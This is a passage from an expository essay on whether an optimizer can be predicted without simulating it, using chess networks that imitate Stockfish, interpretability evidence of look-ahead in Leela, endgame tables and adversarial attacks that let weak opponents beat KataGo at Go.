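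The disagreements make the network much weaker than Stockfish. It was rated 2299 against other programs on Lichess, while Stockfish with the same time limit was rated 2713. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 8% against the engine it copies. We should expect this kind of gap from Vinge's Principle, since a predictor that matched every move would play as well as Stockfish. If the network had an independent 69.4% chance of matching each move, it would match 40 in a row about once in two million games.

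The "grandmaster-level" in the paper's title refers to a rating of 2895, which the network earned in 174 games against humans. Its rating against programs was almost 600 points lower. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; humans often resign lost positions; and programs are better at punishing tactical mistakes. A writer in the online discussion *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* thought the achievement was impressive enough without the label.

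The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It also puts every nearly certain win in the same top band of scores, so it may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves and began one that took five. To reduce this problem, the researchers consulted Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish confirmed those scores, they played the move it ranked highest among the five. The network's ratings therefore include occasional help from a search.

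Its other errors are ordinary blunders. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that it lost to programs mostly because of a single tactical mistake. In one game its bishop took a pawn, and the opponent won the bishop by advancing another pawn. Even a short search would have found that reply.

### What a prediction costs

On a set of 1,000 opening positions, the network took an average of 57 milliseconds per position and Stockfish took 1,525. The network was about 27 times as fast, but it ran on a specialised chip that does a very large number of multiplications at once. It may still do more arithmetic than the search it replaces, as Wolfram's network did when it predicted a cellular automaton. Each pass applies 270 million parameters to 79 symbols, so thirty passes take around 640 billion multiplications. If Stockfish ran on one core of a 3.7 GHz processor, like the one the researchers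 used for its Lichess games, 1.5 seconds would be about 5.6 billion clock cycles, though a core can do several operations per cycle.

Leela's network is a clearer example of a shortcut. It rates all the legal moves in one pass, while the full engine may run it hundreds of times during a search. Ruoss and colleagues measured 4.3 milliseconds for the network alone and 116 milliseconds for Leela with 400 steps of search. The network learns from the results of such searches, so it predicts the engine's choice with one evaluation instead of roughly 400.

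Networks designed specifically for chess are also stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Leela's later design, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that this design outperforms their network with less computation. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer Leela network called BT4 used one pass per move and won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Five games are too few to say much about BT4's rating, but they show that it can play well without searching.

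In both cases, somebody did the searching beforehand. Ruoss and colleagues estimate that scoring their moves took about 8,680 days of Stockfish's time, or nearly 24 years on one machine. Training then took 10 million steps on 128 of Google's chips. Each prediction saves about 1.5 seconds of searching, so it would take about 500 million predictions to make up for the scoring time alone. That is roughly the number of positions in the training set, because each prediction avoids nearly all the work of scoring one position. In the revised version of their paper, they call this amortized planning, after the accounting term for spreading a cost over time.

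The network does more than store the answers it was trained on. The scored moves in its training data take up 1.2 terabytes, while its 270 million parameters would take up about one gigabyte at four bytes each. It also solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without an external search could still be doing some kind of search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for an internal search in a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates it at every layer. Parts called attention heads carry information from one square to another. Because of this structure, researchers can check whether the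 network uses information about a square that will matter only later in the game.

In one puzzle, White's best move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it computes for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, then copied the numbers for one square into its run on the original position. In layer 10, copying the numbers for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved in the puzzle's moves or the alteration reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

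One attention head seemed to carry the information back from the later square to the earlier one. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The researchers also trained a small probe to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

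These results are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves in difficult positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary ones, because the test included only puzzles that a weaker network failed and this one solved. The analysis also followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so it doesn't show whether the network compares several. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, sets a higher standard, calculation, which in chess means making moves in one's head and judging the resulting positions.

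A follow-up partly addresses it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead varies widely with the position.

The network can't be doing a full search, though. With 35 legal moves at each turn, there are about 64 billion sequences of seven moves, counting both players' moves. A single pass applies 109 million parameters to 64 squares, which takes about 7 billion multiplications. That is too few to visit every sequence, let alone evaluate the resulting positions. The network must skip nearly all the sequences, so "a compressed version of the search" seems a fair description of what it does in these puzzles, as long as compression includes leaving things out.

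Some of what it leaves out matters. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still working here. The last layers had shifted towards safer play, but 87.3% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. Adjusting the network's internal numbers to counteract this preference for safety let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

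Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, so someone who predicted the network's move by assuming it would play to win would often have been wrong. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a short search that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have corrected the choice.

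### Storing every answer

Endgame tables take calculating in advance much further. Programmers build them by working backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis. The method is easier to follow in a small game where two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces no counters has already lost. With one, two or three counters, the player can take them all and win. With four, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player loses. Repeating this reasoning for larger piles gives the result for a pile of any size.

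In chess, the program starts by marking every position where the player to move is in checkmate as lost. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

In the counter game, a formula can replace the table, because the player to move loses exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of four. Nobody knows a formula like this for chess, so the full table has to be stored. A king and queen against a king and rook can be placed in at most 64⁴ ways, and either side can be next to move, which gives at most about 34 million positions. Each additional piece multiplies this by around 60, which is why the Lomonosov tables stop at seven pieces and nobody has a table for all 32.

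The tables are exact even where searching forward isn't feasible. To find the 545-move checkmate from its first position, a search would have to look more than 1,000 turns ahead, while a player with the table looks up one entry for each legal move. But several moves may preserve the win, and the table doesn't determine which of them a particular player will choose.

### Whether the copy needs a goal

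Endgame tables do not clearly show that someone can predict an optimizer without attributing a goal to it, because the method assumes that each player wants to win and defines good moves by that goal. The DeepMind network has a similar problem, since its scores are chances of winning and it predicts that Stockfish will choose the move with the highest score.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks by behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly, without seeing any scores. With 9 million parameters, the cloned network matched Stockfish's choice 56.7% of the time, and the network that learned scores matched it 63.0% of the time. The cloned network had about thirty times fewer training examples, but it still played worse when both had the same number. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this is because the best move alone contains less information than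 the scores of all the moves. Even so, 56.7% is far better than guessing among three good moves, and the cloned network's training did not specify that Stockfish plays to win. Attributing a goal to an engine is therefore not the only way to predict its moves without simulating it.

The DeepMind network predicts Stockfish's moves better than it predicts the results of Stockfish's games. Suppose Stockfish, rated 2713, plays a program rated 2500 on the same scale. The Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.77. A forecaster who played the games out with the network, rated 2299, in Stockfish's place would expect about 0.24, and so would pick the wrong favourite even though the network matches more than two thirds of Stockfish's moves. A forecaster who knew only the two programs' ratings and that both play to win would pick the right one. Ratings also depend on earlier games, but on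 far fewer than the 10 million used to train the network.

### Unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how a network that copies a chess engine handles positions unlike those it was trained on. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's moves, using the DeepMind data. They first removed every position where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions make up less than half a percent of the data, and removing them ensured that such positions would be new to the network.

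| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting rows (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network learned the rules of chess well enough to apply them in almost any position, but it copied Stockfish's moves much less well. Some of the drop in accuracy is misleading. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row, and many moves in a starting position are about equally good. With 15 knights, White probably has many winning moves, so choosing a different one from Stockfish may not matter.

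Full games are a better test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it finished 115 rating points above the version at skill level 2, an expected score of 66%. In Chess960 it finished 124 points below the same version, an expected score of 33%. On Lichess, where many opponents are human, its ratings for the two variants were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers think this is because humans also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

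Attributing a goal to Stockfish takes no extra work or training data in these positions, because the goal is still checkmate. The network gives an answer for every position, with no warning when it has become less reliable, whereas an endgame table gives no answer outside its range.

Attributing a goal can also lead to wrong predictions if the goal changes or the ability doesn't carry over. In the variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Stockfish can't play it because Black's aim is no longer checkmate, so the researchers used a version that supports chess variants. Anyone who knows the new rule can easily update the forecast. The copied network, which had not been trained on Horde, won 107 of its 500 games and finished last.

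We need to test whether a player's ability in ordinary chess carries over to Chess960. The smallest DeepMind network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, both measured against other programs. Someone who treated that network as a player trying to win, and assumed it was as strong as before, would have overestimated it by about 500 points. The same assumption is safer for Stockfish, because its strength comes mostly from searching the current position.

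## A superhuman Go program that loses to weak opponents

In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that plays Go like a beginner but beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in most games. Like Stockfish, KataGo searches before each move, but its ability carries over less reliably to unfamiliar positions.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board.

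KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Like Leela, it combines a network with a search. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits a move. The paper put KataGo's rating with 512 visits at about 4500, compared with 3845 for the best human.

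### Training an opponent against one program

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network by having it play about a million games against KataGo networks that did not learn from the games. The small network learned only from its own moves, so it was not trained to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with weak early versions of KataGo, moved to stronger ones as the small network improved, and then gradually increased how much KataGo searched. The training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

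Their first opponent exploited the way games end. A game is over when both players pass, and this opponent reached positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed while behind. The opponent won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

They repeated the training with that rule in place, and the second opponent won in a way that was much harder to prevent. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The opponent then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the opponent began the encirclement on move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might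 have found a saving move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and often drops sharply one move before the capture.

This opponent won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits a move. Over 50 games each, it won 82% against a million visits and 72% against ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour a move even on a powerful home computer.

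The opponent is nevertheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied its games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. In 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. He also won after letting the program start with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

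### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's creator, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original opponent could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions in the same way in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives the win rates of opponents trained to attack each version.

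| KataGo version | Opponent's wins at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repairs | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the researchers spent different amounts of computation on each attack. They stopped the May 2023 attack early to meet a conference deadline.

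Each repair worked against the opponents it was designed for. Tseng and colleagues had also found a weakness in the December 2023 version that they called the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The opponent that used this attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu added examples of this attack and the latest ring attack to the training. The gift opponent then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version, and the earlier ring opponent won only 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring opponent, which won 75% of games against the same version.

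The last row of the table describes their attempt to get ahead of this cycle. Nine times in a row, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat all the earlier opponents but not the newest one. It also got worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo of June 2022.

They also replaced KataGo's type of network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 65,536 visits per move, the new program lost 78% of its games to an opponent trained against it, so the attack can succeed against more than one kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that choose moves the way it does.

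### A right goal and a wrong estimate of ability

KataGo can lose to weak opponents, although a forecaster before 2022 might have predicted that it would beat any beginner because its goal is to win and it is far stronger. The assumption about its goal seems correct. Extra search should help KataGo win only if it is steering towards a win, and the opponent's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo searched more. Wang and colleagues also examined ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 visits. Given 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

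KataGo's passing mistake lost the game under the rules that Wang and colleagues had set, which its training had included. Some people suggested that KataGo was pursuing the wrong goal by following a human convention, in which players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. But Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo play this way. After its final move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, although it was about to lose.

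KataGo is also stronger than a beginner in the usual sense, since it would win almost every game against ordinary beginners. But that does not mean it can do everything a beginner can. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if there is no point at which a reasonably skilled human could take over and consistently do much better. KataGo is not human-robust, because an amateur who took over in time could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. The forecast failed because it depended on KataGo's ability carrying over to every position.

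According to Wang and colleagues, Wu's explanation is that information passes through the network from stone to stone, and when it has gone all the way round a ring, the network counts the same liberties again and greatly overestimates the ring's safety. A commenter in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* adds that this way of counting would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. The transformer's losses suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Another discussion, *Beyond the board*, emphasises that rings are rare in self-play, so a program sees too few to learn how to handle them. That would apply to either kind of network.

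To be useful, an estimate of KataGo's ability has to come from earlier games, and those games hardly ever included positions with rings. Someone could correctly say in defense of the forecast that KataGo lacked the ability to win from these positions, so the forecast never covered them. But a forecaster who decides what a program can do only after seeing the result can never be wrong, as with Dennett's lectern. The positions resemble the starting values from which the square-root program diverges, except that nobody has a formula for where they begin and an opponent can steer the game into them.

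Trusting KataGo's ability can also make a spectator misread its moves. Someone who watched KataGo ignore the stones closing in on its ring might conclude that the ring was safe. The same reasoning makes a surprising sacrifice by Deep Blue alarming.

### Ratings when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The ring opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the ring opponent. Ratings can't represent this cycle, because each player has only one number. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% corresponds to a rating lead of about 620 points. If KataGo's rating is at least 4500, the ring opponent's should be above 5100. A novice who usually beats the ring opponent would need a still higher rating, more than 1,200 points above the best human player's.

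The opponent got its KGS rank of 17 kyu from games against humans, and a player of that rank should have practically no chance against KataGo. Its results against humans would not have revealed that it wins 97% of its games against a superhuman program. Wang and colleagues also estimated KataGo's strength by comparing it with programs that had played professionals, which assumes that ratings can be chained together.

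Repairing KataGo produced another circle of wins, this time entirely among programs. The version from the nine rounds of repair beats the original ring opponent, the ring opponent beats the June 2022 KataGo, and the June 2022 KataGo beats the repaired version in two games out of three. Some theorists had expected such circles to become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger.

The original ring opponent also does much worse against one of KataGo's weak early versions than against the strong version. Wang and colleagues think the early version does better because it often makes unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happen to save the ring.

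### What access to the program revealed

Anyone can download KataGo's code and network, so it comes close to being a fully specified system. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Wang and colleagues learned of it only after the program they trained to play against KataGo had found it. They deliberately gave that program no access to KataGo's parameters and let it learn only by running the network and playing games.

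The researchers later found traces of the weakness inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that one contained a complete ring and the other a broken one. From layer 26 onwards, a few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions. This comparison required knowing that rings mattered. The researchers didn't try to discover the flaw by studying the parameters, so their work doesn't show that this would have been impossible.

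Simulation could easily have predicted the result against any particular opponent. Someone with both programs could have played ten games between them and seen KataGo lose nearly all of them. The hard part was knowing which opponent to try. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that play random moves, fill in the edge of the board or mirror KataGo's moves, and none of them did well once KataGo had even four visits. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody could check them all. Training an opponent found a weakness after only about a million games, but a failed attempt would not have proved that there was none.

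### Ordinary opponents

Recent results support the reply that KataGo still beats nearly everyone. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Pelrine, who is far weaker than Shin, had beaten a version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

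The following month, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo, said that he knew how to beat the best programs. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he called the method "playing dumb" and claimed that it can work even with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favour. The report gives no game results, so it is weak evidence about current programs. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, and KataGo's developers had already started releasing stronger ones that month. We therefore can't infer from that study's win rates how often the KataGo that Shin played would lose to an opponent trained against it.

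The reply is right about opponents who aren't looking for a weakness, but it understates the exception. Versions of the ring attack have worked on several other Go programs, and humans can learn it. How much the exception matters depends on who chooses the opponent. Suppose one player in a thousand knows the attack and always wins with it. A forecaster who backed KataGo against players drawn at random would lose only about one bet in a thousand because of the attack. If the forecaster offered the same bet to anyone who wanted to challenge KataGo for money, many of the challengers would know the attack. KataGo's goal and rating would be the same in both cases.
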